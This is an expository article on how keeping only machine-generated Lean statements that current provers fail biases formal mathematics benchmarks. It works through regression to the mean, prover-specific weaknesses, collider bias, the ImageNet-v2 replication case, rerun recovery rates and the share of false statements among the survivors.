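# Selection bias in formal mathematics problems kept because current provers fail them

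## Generated formal statements and the practice of keeping the unsolved ones

A proof assistant is a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. AI developers use proof assistants to test how well their systems do mathematics, because a machine can then mark every answer. These tests need hard problems, and one easy way to get them is to have a language model write thousands of mathematical statements, run automatic provers on them, and keep the ones the provers fail to prove. This method selects problems by the same outcome that the test will later measure, so it can introduce selection bias. The problems may seem hard for reasons that have little to do with the mathematics in them.

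### Lean, its library and its checker

Lean, the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, is a programming language that Microsoft developed in the early 2010s to verify software. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) says the main reason to choose Lean is its library, Mathlib. Mathlib has over two million lines of definitions and proved theorems, covering most of undergraduate mathematics, much of what graduate students learn and some research topics.

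A Lean proof counts if the kernel accepts it, however it was produced, even by a language model's guesswork. The kernel is a small section of code that checks a proof against basic logical axioms. Programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version is therefore unlikely to turn up in another. Lean has had a soundness bug, the kind of flaw that can let a false theorem through, but it is still hard to think of a stricter way to mark a test.

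Here is a short formal statement of the kind that Onda, Kasaura and colleagues (2025), in *LeanConjecturer*, obtained from a language model:

```
variable {X : Type*} [TopologicalSpace X]

theorem semi_open_of_open (A : Set X) (h : IsOpen A) : SemiOpen A := by
  sorry
```

The first line fixes a topological space `X`, a collection of points together with a rule for which sets of points are open. (On the number line, an interval without its endpoints is open.) The word `theorem` introduces a claim named `semi_open_of_open`. Next, `(A : Set X)` means "let A be any set of points of X", and `(h : IsOpen A)` is a hypothesis, labelled `h`, that A is open. The claim, after the next colon, is that A is semi-open, so the theorem is that every open set is semi-open. An earlier line in the same file defines a set as semi-open if it lies inside the closure of its interior. Taking the interior removes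 a set's edge points, and taking the closure adds them all. Finally, `:= by` opens the proof, and `sorry` is a placeholder that allows a statement to stand without one.

To replace `sorry`, a prover writes tactics, which are commands that carry out a step of the argument or search for one. This proof needs two facts from the library, that an open set equals its interior and that every set lies inside its closure. The tactic `apply subset_closure` uses the second fact by name. The tactic `exact?` instead searches for an existing theorem that settles the goal at once, while `aesop` tries combinations of routine steps, such as simplifying an expression, splitting into cases or applying a rule that the library's authors registered for it.

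Before any proof exists, Lean's type check confirms that every symbol in the statement is defined and that the pieces fit together, but it does not check whether the statement is true. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on reading such code, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. Lean compiles it, but the statement is trivially false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It lacks the hypothesis that the numbers are positive, which makes it a misformalised statement, one that does not express what its author meant. No proof of it will ever compile, so a program that counts failed proof attempts cannot distinguish it from a very difficult theorem.

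### From seed file to unsolved statement

LeanConjecturer is a convenient example of a generation pipeline because Onda and colleagues report how many statements remained after each stage. They used 40 files from Mathlib as seeds. The program shows each seed file to a language model, OpenAI's o3, and asks for as many slight variations on its theorems as possible, without proofs. The model writes only the statements, and a fixed rule then copies the surrounding declarations, such as the line about `X` above, from the seed file. This is because models that write everything themselves often import libraries and cite lemmas that do not exist.

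The 40 files yielded 12,289 candidates. The words "as many as possible" in the prompt mattered a great deal. From a Mathlib file with a single theorem, the prompt without them produced one candidate, which failed the type check, while the prompt with them produced 412, of which 392 passed.

For the type check, the program puts `sorry` in place of a proof and keeps the candidate if Lean's only warning concerns the `sorry`. That left 10,950 candidates. To test for novelty, the program then runs `exact?` with access to all of Mathlib and the previously generated statements, and drops the candidate if something there proves it immediately. This was by far the largest cut, leaving 4,130 candidates. More than six in ten of the well-formed candidates therefore restated, or followed immediately from, a statement already in Mathlib or generated earlier.

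Onda and colleagues count a statement as non-trivial if the tactic `aesop` fails to prove it. Of the candidates that had got past `exact?`, `aesop` proved only 354, leaving 3,776. They take this final count as an indication that the system can pose challenges for state-of-the-art provers, but the failure of one general-purpose tactic is weak evidence for that. One of the results they single out as interesting and non-trivial is a theorem relating two kinds of nearly open set, which they themselves call straightforward to prove.

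Statements that are well-formed and new go into a fresh file, which seeds the next round, up to a limit of 15 rounds. For 25 of the 40 files, the model was still producing new statements when it reached the limit.

Up to this point, no serious prover has tried to prove any of the statements. Onda and colleagues then tested the seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model trained to write Lean proofs, on 192 generated statements about interiors and closures. They did not sort the true statements from the false ones first. The model had 128 attempts at each statement. It proved 47 and failed on 145.

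Of the 24,576 attempts behind those totals, 2,285 succeeded, all on the 47 solved statements, where the model succeeded about 38% of the time on average. Onda and colleagues then trained the model on these same statements, later adding others about semi-open sets. Successful attempts rose to 5,307, but the number of solved statements rose only to 50. The model had become far more reliable on statements it could already prove and had made little progress on the rest. The remaining 142 may be mostly false, or they may need a step that the model never happens to try and so is never rewarded for; a count of failures is consistent with either explanation.

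The last stage of a pipeline is deciding which statements to keep. Onda and colleagues wanted training material, so they had no reason to discard the statements the prover could solve. Someone building a hard test from the same run would discard those 47 and keep the 145 it couldn't solve.

### Which failures count

That decision is the failure filter. One or more provers, called the filter provers, try to prove every candidate, each with an attempt budget that sets the number of tries, the time limit and the tools. The filter discards a candidate as soon as the kernel accepts a proof from any of these provers, and the statements that remain are called the survivors.

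LeanConjecturer's triviality test differs from a failure filter because it discards only statements that a weak tactic, `aesop`, can prove. A strong prover can then prove a good part of the remainder, as DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did for some of the topology statements. After a failure filter, no such second pass is available, because the builder has already used the strongest prover at hand.

Training loops often follow another rule and keep the statements that a strong prover solves only sometimes. Onda and colleagues describe one such loop, the Self-play Theorem Prover, in which a language model invents conjectures that are "barely provable" for the current prover. Each such conjecture has at least one proof that the kernel has accepted, so it is certainly true. A mathematician who doubts that it is interesting can read the proof and see what the proof required.

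The statements that survive the failure filter have no known proof. Lean's kernel can confirm a proof, but it has nothing to check when a prover fails to find one. Onda and colleagues write that when `exact?` and `aesop` both fail, a conjecture's "truth value remains undetermined", and the same holds after a much better prover fails. Lean has established only that the surviving statements are well-formed. Their survival shows that the filter provers did not prove them within the budget, not that those provers never could.

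### Why anyone would build a test this way

*MathlibLemma* (Liu, Xie et al., 2026) reports that the best reported success rates on miniF2F, a standard set of formalized competition problems, rose from 50% to 96% within a few years. A test can hardly rank the leading systems when they all score in the nineties. OpenAI said it moved its evaluations to harder problems because performance on its existing mathematics benchmarks had saturated, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. By contrast, when a pool keeps only the problems that a chosen set of provers failed, those provers start with a score of zero by construction.

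Generated statements are also plentiful. Mathlib has roughly 6,000 files, and LeanConjecturer averaged 103 new statements per file across the 40 it used. At that rate the full library would yield around 600,000, even without a higher limit on rounds or a second generator. No person has to write them, whereas formalising mathematics by hand is slow even for experts. The problems that people have formalised in bulk come largely from competitions, so they favour short, self-contained puzzles, while a generator can cover whatever the library covers. When provers improve, the builder can run the filter again to get a new pool.

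The strongest attraction of formal problems is probably that their proofs can be marked automatically. In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs mathematics benchmarks, announced a test of 68 open problems. It said that checking proofs in ordinary language is laborious, and that Lean removes this obstacle. If the formal statement is right, any proof that passes Lean's checks can be trusted. Google's Formal Conjectures project had already formalised 50 of the problems, but AI wrote the other 18 statements, and Epoch AI warned that there might be errors.

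Neither an open problem nor a generated statement kept because provers failed on it comes with a proof. But people posed those 68 problems and thought them worth writing down, and anyone who doubts a formal version can compare it with the original. A generated statement has no original to compare it with, and quite possibly nobody has ever read it.

### What a current prover is, in late 2026

Claims that current provers fail a problem can go out of date, and in 2026 they did so quickly. In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presents results on long-standing open problems from an internal version of its model Astra. The computation to find the solutions would cost about $2,000 in total at the prices OpenAI charged for another of its models, and Astra then formalised each argument in Lean. In October the company released 722 manuscripts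 from another unreleased model, which it had given roughly 4,000 problems. Most of the results came from one fixed procedure and took about three hours of heavy computation each. Around 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, though Xena cautions that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is some 17 million lines of Lean, and the organisation that develops Lean and the Mathlib Initiative certified both the statement and the proof a day later, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. In early December, International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*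 (2026) cited the mathematician James Maynard's remark that no human yet fully understands it.

A model with seven billion parameters and 128 attempts is a weak test compared with these systems. The gap is partly due to the model's age and partly due to cost. A laboratory can spend three hours of top-grade computation on a problem that mathematicians care about, but hardly anyone will spend that on each of several thousand machine-written lemmas, most of which will be discarded. Liu and colleagues, who tested GPT-5.1 on their own generated statements, left out its medium and high reasoning settings because they were too slow and expensive at that scale. So "current provers" in a dataset's description often means the provers that were cheap enough to run in bulk when the dataset was built.

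A system from late 2026 might prove many of the 145 topology statements in an afternoon. No sound prover, however strong, will ever prove any that are false. For the true statements that remain unproved longest, the failure record lists only the provers used and a budget, so we can't tell from it whether those statements are deep or only awkward for those provers.

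## What selecting on failure does to a pool of problems

Some statements survive a failure filter because they are hard for every prover. Others survive because the one prover used for filtering is weak on that kind of statement, or because it failed by chance. Basic probability shows roughly how large each of these effects can be. Suppose for now that every statement in the pool is true.

### Bad luck

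A language-model prover writes its attempts partly at random, so it can fail on a statement in one run and prove it in the next. Its success rate on a statement is the probability that a single attempt proves it. If the success rate is 10%, the probability of eight failures in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) gives it as 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the success rate of a single attempt and the attempts are independent. A statement therefore remains unproved after k attempts with probability (1 − p)ᵏ.

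If a pool has 9,000 statements with success rates p spread evenly between 0 and 1, and only those that a prover fails to prove in eight independent attempts are kept, about 1,000 statements survive. This is because each statement survives with probability (1 − p)⁸, which averages 1/9 over the pool. The survivors' success rates are skewed towards 0, since the filter keeps nearly every statement with p close to 0 and almost none with p close to 1. Their density is 9(1 − p)⁸, which has a mean of 1/10.

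Suppose the same prover, unchanged, makes eight fresh attempts at each of the 1,000 survivors. A statement remains unsolved after both rounds only if all 16 attempts fail. The average of (1 − p)¹⁶ is 1/17, so about 529 of the original 9,000 statements remain. The prover therefore solves about 471 of the survivors in the second round, and its score on this pool rises from zero, which was guaranteed by the selection, to 8/17, or 47%. This is an example of regression to the mean. Results selected for being extreme are usually less extreme on a second measurement, because chance helped to make them extreme the first time.

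Allowing more attempts doesn't fix this. With 128 attempts for the filter and 128 fresh ones afterwards, the prover solves 128/257 of the survivors, just under half. The survivors are much harder than before, with a mean success rate of 1/130, but the prover also gets 16 times as many attempts at each one.

What does change the answer is how many statements have success rates close to zero. The usual way to model this is the Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose density is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. The even spread is the case a = b = 1, and a smaller value of a piles up more statements near zero. Schaeffer and colleagues derive the share of statements still unsolved after k attempts, which one can write as a product of k fractions:

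S(k) = b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1)

Each fraction is the probability that the next attempt fails, given that all the earlier ones did. The survivors' success rates again follow a Beta distribution, with b + k in place of b, so their mean is a/(a + b + k). Another m attempts per problem solve a share 1 − S(k + m)/S(k) of the survivors. When m equals k and both are large, that share is close to 1 − 2⁻ᵃ, which is a half for the even spread (a = 1) and 13% for a = 0.2.

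The table shows this for a filter of eight attempts. The last row mixes an even spread with a block of statements that the prover can never solve, perhaps because they need a step it never tries.

| Success rates before filtering | Survive 8 attempts | Survivors' mean success rate | Solved by 8 fresh attempts | Solved by 1,000 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread (a = 1, b = 1) | 11% | 10% | 47% | 99% |
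| Many near zero (a = 0.2, b = 1) | 60% | 2% | 12% | 61% |
| Even spread for four fifths, exactly zero for one fifth | 29% | 3% | 14% | 30% |

Eight fresh attempts give almost the same result for the last two pools. With 1,000 attempts the results differ, because the pool with many success rates near zero keeps yielding proofs, while the pool with a block of problems at exactly zero can never go above 31%.

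Schaeffer and colleagues took their mathematics data from *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an experiment that drew 10,000 answers per problem from each model. On each of 128 competition problems, the chance that a Pythia model (one of a family of small, open language models) failed every attempt fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula requires. The share of problems unsolved fell much more slowly, because a minority of problems had tiny success rates. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that this slow decline follows a power law exactly when the density of success rates near zero has the Beta shape, with the parameter a as the exponent. Their fitted exponents run from 0.19 for the smallest model to 0.37 for the largest. On the largest model's fitted curve, a filter of 5,000 attempts would leave 16% of the problems, and 5,000 more attempts would solve about a fifth of those.

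These were weak models, and the problems asked for an answer rather than a Lean proof. Schaeffer and colleagues also suspect that the shape comes partly from benchmark designers trying to include a range of difficulty. Nobody does that for a pool of machine-written lemmas, so the shape there could be quite different.

*ProofGap* (2026) measures this more directly for Lean. It takes 26,116 single steps from written solutions, turns each into a formal target, and reports how many targets three specialised provers solve within one, three and eight attempts. The best prover, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, solved 32.85% within three attempts and 35.39% within eight, so the five extra attempts recovered 3.8% of the targets it had failed three times. The figure is 2.1% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and 1.8% for Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B. If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would be 56%. Luck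 therefore explains very few of the failures that remain after three attempts on these targets. This pattern would arise if many targets had success rates near zero, or if the provers couldn't solve many of them at all.

Retries recover far more failures on some other tasks. *Blind Spots* (2026) tested models on tasks done by typing commands into a computer terminal, with 32 independent attempts per task. On one task set, the large model GLM-5.2 solved 72.8% at the first attempt and 92.0% within 32, so the extra attempts recovered 71% of its first failures. For a small model, Tmax-9B, they recovered 64%. The larger number of retries explains some of the difference from the Lean targets, but probably not most of it, since seven retries after one failure recovered only 12% of the Lean targets for Goedel-Prover-V2-8B.

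LeanConjecturer's topology statements look more like the Lean targets. Training on the same statements added three to the number solved, and it should have added more if many of the failures had been near misses. This result doesn't isolate the effect of luck, though, because the training changed the prover.

The number of attempts per problem also limits how well a filter can distinguish between low success rates. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) notes that with n samples per problem, any success rate below 1/n will probably look like zero. Its experiments therefore used at least 16,384 samples per problem. Eight failed attempts are weak evidence about whether the true rate is one in twenty or one in a million.

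### Weaknesses peculiar to one prover

Fresh attempts remove the effect of luck, but the prover still has the same training gaps and search method. To separate their effects from shared difficulty, we can write the difficulty of a statement for prover j as D + Qⱼ, where D is the same for every prover and Qⱼ is specific to prover j. A positive Qⱼ makes the statement harder for that prover than for others, and a negative Qⱼ makes it easier. We call difficulty that comes from Qⱼ prover-specific hardness.

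Suppose D and Qⱼ are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the prover fails on the hardest tenth of the pool. The sum D + Qⱼ has variance 2, so its standard deviation is 1.414. The top tenth of a normal distribution averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, so the problems kept have an average difficulty of 1.755 × 1.414 = 2.48 for this prover. D and Qⱼ contribute equally to this average because they have equal variance, so only 1.24 of it is common difficulty.

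A second prover that is equally able but has its own independent Q faces only that 1.24 on average. It would solve about 68% of the survivors, while the first prover solves none. Luck plays no part in this gap, because in this model a prover always solves a statement below its threshold and never solves one above it.

In general, the common share of the excess is Var D / (Var D + Var Q), where Var is variance. Equal variances are an assumption that simplifies the arithmetic. If the variance of Q were three times that of D, the common share would fall to a quarter, and if all provers had the same weaknesses, it would be 100%.

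Lean provers differ in what they can solve. *SorryDB* (2026) tested them on unfinished proofs from real Lean projects and found that together they solved more tasks than the strongest prover did alone. Part of that could be luck, since each prover had a limited number of tries. But *SorryDB* also found that provers specialised for whole theorems did worse outside competition mathematics, and suggests that their training on older versions of Lean may be one reason. That would be a systematic weakness, which more attempts would do little to fix.

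In the model, D includes everything that makes a statement hard for all provers, not only mathematical depth, meaning difficulty that comes from the ideas a proof needs. A routine calculation that is too long for any prover's budget raises D. So does a definition about which Mathlib has no lemmas yet, because every prover has to build the basic facts from nothing. When a second and a third prover fail on a statement, its D is probably high, but they may all be failing for reasons like these rather than because the proof needs difficult ideas.

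### A correlation that the filter creates

Selecting on failure also changes how D and Qⱼ are related. Suppose a pool has 400 statements, with 100 in each combination of low or high D and low or high Qⱼ, and the prover fails whenever at least one of the two is high.

| | Low Qⱼ | High Qⱼ |
|---|---|---|
| Low D | 100 before, 0 survive | 100 before, 100 survive |
| High D | 100 before, 100 survive | 100 before, 100 survive |

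In the full pool, D and Qⱼ are unrelated, and half the statements have a high Qⱼ whether D is low or high. Among the 300 survivors, every statement with low D has a high Qⱼ, because otherwise the prover would have solved it, but only half of those with high D do. The filter therefore changes the correlation from zero to −0.5. In the bell-curve model, keeping the hardest tenth gives a correlation of −0.71.

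Epidemiologists know this as collider bias. In *Collider scope*, Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) describe a collider as a variable that two other variables influence independently, and they argue that selection into a study can amount to conditioning on one. *Clarifying the causes of consistent and inconsistent findings in genetics* gives the example of a university that admits students for academic ability, sporting ability or both. The two abilities are negatively correlated among its students, even if they are uncorrelated among applicants. According to *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*, collider bias is one proposed explanation for the "obesity paradox", the finding that obesity often goes with lower mortality among older or chronically ill people.

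In the table above, the language model that wrote the statements produces depth and clumsiness together as often as either alone. The filter alone creates a pattern in which the remaining statements with difficult ideas tend to have clean, familiar formulations and the clumsy ones tend to be shallow. Someone who studies only the remaining statements to find out what makes statements hard might conclude that the model produces either depth or clumsiness but rarely both. Checking that conclusion requires a comparison with the statements that the provers solved, which a builder can't make after deleting them.

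If a mathematician proves a survivor in two lines, its D is probably low, and it likely survived because of a high Qⱼ or bad luck. If the builder can recognise and remove the statements that are awkward for the filter prover, the remaining problems will have higher D on average. In the table, all 100 survivors with low Qⱼ have high D.

### Panels of filter provers

Filtering with several provers can reduce the effect of prover-specific hardness. Suppose the builder scores each statement by its average difficulty for m provers, whose Q values are independent, and keeps the hardest statements. Averaging doesn't change D but divides the variance of Q by m, so the common share becomes Var D / (Var D + Var Q/m). If D and Q have equal variances, that share is 0.5 for one prover, 0.67 for two and 0.8 for four.

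Actual failure filters discard a statement as soon as any prover solves it, instead of averaging. In the bell-curve model, this makes no difference to the common share. If four provers each fail on a tenth of the pool, all four fail on about 0.9% of it. The average difficulty of those survivors for a member of the panel is 2.85, of which 2.28 is common, so the common share is again 0.8. But the pool is much smaller. Out of 100,000 candidates, 10,000 would survive one filter prover and about 900 would survive four.

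The calculation depends heavily on the provers' weaknesses being independent. Provers that learned from the same data, started from the same base model or rely on the same library will share some weaknesses, and adding more such provers doesn't average those out. To see how much this matters, suppose half of the variance of Q is common to the whole panel and half is specific to each prover.

| Filter provers | Common share, Q independent | Common share, half of Q's variance shared by the panel |
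|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 57% |
| 4 | 80% | 62% |
| 16 | 94% | 65% |

The right-hand column stays at or below 67%, however many provers join the panel. Even this limit may be hard to notice, because the panel's members will fail on the same statements, which looks like evidence that those statements are hard for every prover. A prover from outside the panel's family would solve more of the remaining problems than any member would.

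*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives some reason to expect provers to share failures. It compared language models on multiple-choice questions and measured how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong. Agreement was substantially higher for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and also for pairs of models that were individually accurate. A panel of the strongest available provers, the obvious choice, may therefore share more failures than a panel of weaker ones. The evidence from multiple-choice questions is indirect, because two models can agree on a wrong answer that is tempting, and a failed proof search has no real equivalent of that. The extent to which Lean provers share failures still needs to be measured directly.

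A panel also reduces the effect of luck because it makes more attempts in total, such as 32 for four provers with eight attempts each. Thirty-two failures are stronger evidence that a statement is hard for current provers than a single prover's eight. But if all four provers have a 2% chance of proving the statement on each attempt, all 32 attempts will still fail with probability 0.98³², or 52%.

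### A documented case: the second ImageNet

Computer vision has a well-studied example of selecting on a noisy measurement. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers long used to test image-recognition systems. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set, ImageNet-v2, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Systems that did well on the old test scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new one, even though people seemed to find the two sets equally easy.

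The measure of easiness was selection frequency, the share of paid annotators who agree that a photograph matches its label. Recht and colleagues collected candidate photographs from Flickr, estimated each one's selection frequency from about ten annotators, and chose candidates so that the estimates matched those of the old test set.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that the problem came from matching photographs on noisy scores, each based on ten annotators. The Flickr candidates were on the whole less clear than ImageNet's photographs, which had already been selected for quality, so a high score for a Flickr candidate was more likely to be partly due to luck. Matching on the scores therefore brought in photographs that were less clear than the ImageNet photographs they were supposed to match.

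Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. If the old test set follows a Beta distribution with parameters a + 1 and b, and the candidates follow one with a and b, then matching with n annotators produces a mixture in which a share n/(n + a + b) follows the old test set's distribution and the rest follows that of the unfiltered candidates. With a = b = 2 and ten annotators, 29% of the new test set would follow the distribution of the unfiltered Flickr candidates. With 40 annotators that share falls to 9%, and it stays above zero for any finite number of annotators.

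Engstrom and colleagues then measured the real photographs again, with 40 new annotators for each. Recht and colleagues had found average selection frequencies of 71% for the old set and 73% for the new one. The new measurements were 85.2% and 80.7%, which put the new set 4.5 points behind the old one instead of two points ahead. Both figures rose, probably because Engstrom and colleagues screened annotators more strictly. Adjusting for the remeasured frequencies cut the average accuracy gap from 11.7 points to 5.7, and statistically modeling the remaining noise cut it to 3.6, give or take 1.5. About 8 of the 11.7 points therefore came from selecting on a noisy score.

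A change of annotators can't fully explain this, because the bias also appears in the original data. Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five of the original annotators instead of ten, and the accuracy gap grew from 12% to 14%. When they selected photographs using five annotators and checked them against the other annotations, they found that the first five had overestimated selection frequency by two to three points.

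A failure filter keeps theorems with zero successes, and these are easier than they look. The error ran the other way in ImageNet-v2, where photographs picked for high scores were harder than they looked. Engstrom and colleagues also mention an error they didn't model: some annotators are more likely than others to accept or reject any picture. Like Qⱼ, this error comes from the measurer, and asking the same people again wouldn't remove it.

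### Running the filter again

The remedy for luck is to run the filter provers again on the survivors, with fresh attempts, and publish the share they solve, called the recovery rate. In the first example above, the recovery rate is 47%, which shows that the filter provers' earlier score of zero on these problems was largely due to chance. The second run takes far fewer attempts than the original filter, at most 8,000 for the 1,000 survivors compared with up to 72,000 for the 9,000 candidates.

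The old attempts can't supply this number. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a pile of fair coins, each flipped ten times, from which they keep only the coins that land heads every time. The kept coins have the same record as two-headed coins, and only new flips can tell them apart. Similarly, the standard estimate of pass@k from n recorded attempts is zero for every k up to n if a statement has no successes.

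The builder also should not drop the newly solved statements and present the rest as the corrected pool with a recovery rate of zero. Dropping them is reasonable, but it amounts to filtering with 16 attempts instead of eight. In the even-spread example, eight more attempts would solve another 32% of the remaining statements. The published rate has to come from a run that was not used to select the statements.

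The new attempts must also be independent of one another. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found no detectable link between a model's errors on different questions when each answer was drawn independently. A link appeared when all the questions in one pass shared a random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) or worked examples in the prompt. With a shared seed, one unlucky draw can affect a whole batch of statements, so the recovery run needs a new seed for each statement.

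Papers also differ in what they count as an attempt. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) starts every attempt from scratch, so its pass@2048 means 2,048 independent tries. In *CAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of applied mathematics in Lean, the prover revises a failed proof step by step, and Pass@32 means success within 32 turns of a single sequence of revisions. The formula (1 − p)ᵏ doesn't apply to those turns, because each depends on the ones before it. For this type of prover, an independent attempt is a whole new sequence of revisions.

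When the filter and the rerun have equal budgets, the recovery rate R also allows a rough forecast for larger budgets. R is close to 1 − 2⁻ᵃ, so a rate of 13% suggests that a is near 0.2, and ten times as many attempts in total would then still leave about 63% of the survivors unsolved. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a fuller version, which fits a scaled Beta distribution to the observed success rates and averages 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ over it. Both forecasts depend on the part of the curve closest to zero, where there is least data. If some of the survivors have a success rate of exactly zero, as in the last row of the first table, the forecast will overestimate how many can be proved.

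A builder who uses a panel of provers should report the recovery rate for each prover as well as for the whole panel, because one erratic prover could account for most of the recovered statements. If every prover's rate is close to zero, bad luck is unlikely to explain the failures at that budget, and the remaining statements are either very hard for the panel or false.

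## False and unprovable statements among the unsolved

The calculations in the last section assumed that every statement in the pool is true. Language models also write false statements and, more rarely, statements that Lean's axioms can neither prove nor refute. No sound prover can prove either kind, so their success rate is exactly zero at every budget and they pass any failure filter.

Let f be the unprovable share of the generated statements, and let q be the probability that a provable one survives the filter. The filter keeps all of the unprovable statements and a share q of the others, so the unprovable share of the survivors is

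f / (f + (1 − f)q)

With 10,000 candidates and f = 10%, the result depends heavily on how strong the filter provers are:

| Share of provable statements that the filter provers miss (q) | Provable survivors | Unprovable survivors | Unprovable share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7,200 | 1,000 | 12% |
| 10% | 900 | 1,000 | 53% |
| 2% | 180 | 1,000 | 85% |

A stronger filter prover removes more of the provable statements but none of the false or unprovable ones, so these make up a larger share of what remains. Following the last section's advice makes this worse, because more attempts and a larger panel both lower q. In the bottom row, even a perfect prover could score only 15%. A second run of the filter would prove very few of the statements in that pool, and the builder might well conclude that the problems are very hard.

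### How many generated statements are unprovable

MathlibLemma offers the fullest evidence for the value of f. Liu and colleagues built it to find "folklore lemmas", facts that mathematicians use without comment but that Mathlib may lack. The program gives GPT-5.1 a Mathlib file and prompts it to write at least 100 such facts as Lean statements without proofs. The same model then classifies each statement as mathematically correct or incorrect, ignoring syntax errors, and revises those that Lean rejects for up to ten rounds.

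The model proposed 9,148 statements from 109 files. It judged 6,150 of them correct, and 4,317 of those compiled after repair. The tactic `aesop` proved 289, which left 4,028. Liu and colleagues checked 53 of the statements the model rejected and found 54% false and 46% valid, so the judging step removed many valid statements along with the false ones. The model judges statements before they are repaired, and no later step checks whether a repair changed a statement's meaning.

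Liu and colleagues then gave the 4,028 statements to seven models. Each model had one attempt and two rounds of repair, in which it saw Lean's error messages. None of the models could search Mathlib. The best one, GPT-5.1 on its low reasoning setting, proved 19.39%. Together the seven proved 37.39%, or 1,506 statements.

Liu and colleagues take the gap between those two figures as evidence that the models have very different strengths. Different strengths surely explain some of it. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a model trained to write Lean proofs, beat GPT-5.1 by 27% to 22% on basic topics such as real analysis and matrices, but scored 8% to GPT-5.1's 19% on abstract ones such as category theory. However, the seven models together had 21 tries at each statement, while the best model alone had three. Without a run that gives one model 21 tries, there is no way to tell how much of the gap comes from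 the extra attempts.

Expert formalizers checked the quality of the remaining 2,522 statements by trying to prove 138 of them, taking up to two from each source file. They proved 107, or 78%. Of the other 31, 25 lacked a hypothesis or left some dependency unstated, five seemed false as written, and one seemed true but needed a lot of formal groundwork.

Missing hypotheses can be hard to spot. For example, the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values if both variables have one. Mathlib defines the integral of a non-integrable function as 0. If X is a random variable without an expected value and Y = 1 − X, then X + Y is always 1 and has expected value 1, but Mathlib gives X and Y expected values of 0. A Lean statement that omits the two integrability hypotheses is therefore false, although it looks like a fact from a first course in probability.

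The 78% is easy to overinterpret. The experts could use all of Mathlib, search tools and AI assistance, while the models had to recall Mathlib's lemma names from memory, so much of the difference between them may come from the experts' ability to look things up. An expert's failure to prove a statement also doesn't make it false. The three categories are the experts' diagnoses, which are weaker evidence than a refutation, a Lean-checked proof that a statement is false.

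With that caution, the audit gives an estimate of f. The 1,506 solved statements are all provable. If the 2,522 unsolved statements are unprovable at the audit's rate of 30 in 138, the pool contains about 550 unprovable statements, and f is about 14%. In a second audit, the experts proved 79 of 94 unsolved statements from five files, which would put f at about 10%. In a small pilot with no failure filter, Liu and colleagues had reviewers examine every statement that compiled, and 117 of 123 were found provable, leaving about 5%. So f is probably between 5% and 14% for this generator after its judging step. Without that step, f might be around a quarter, if the rejected statements had compiled as often as the others.

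Taking 14%, one can work out how the same 4,028 statements would look after different filters. The last two rows are projections.

| Filter | Survivors | Estimated unprovable share |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, 16 attempts | 4,015 | 14% |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 3,247 | 17% |
| All seven models | 2,522 | 22% |
| A prover that misses 10% of the provable statements | about 900 | 61% |
| A prover that misses 2% of the provable statements | about 620 | 89% |

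The 22% that the experts could not prove therefore depends on the provers of 2025, which did the filtering. If a much stronger prover filtered problems from the same generator, experts should fail to prove a far larger share of those left.

### The same statements with a weaker and a stronger prover

This happened in a set of geometry statements, where Lean confirmed which ones were false. In *MechGeo*, Shen, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected 200 known plane geometry problems and theorems. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote each one in a simple geometry language, and a fixed program converted the result into Lean. Their prover, GeoProver, then tried to prove or refute each statement. A refutation usually gives coordinates for points that satisfy all the hypotheses but not the conclusion.

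With the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro and two hours per statement, GeoProver proved 67 of the 200. With the stronger GPT-5.6-Sol and all other settings unchanged, it proved 145, refuted 45 and ran out of time on the remaining 10. Shen and colleagues count only proofs for the weaker version, but a false statement cannot be proved, so all 45 must be among the 133 that the weaker version failed to prove. At least 34% of those 133 were therefore false. For the stronger version, the figure is 45 out of 55, or 82%.

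The pattern is even stronger in Lean-IMO-Bench, a set of formal problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), although it has only 14 geometry statements. The best earlier system had proved two of them. GeoProver proved 12 and refuted the other two. The share of unproved statements that were false therefore rose from one in six to 100%.

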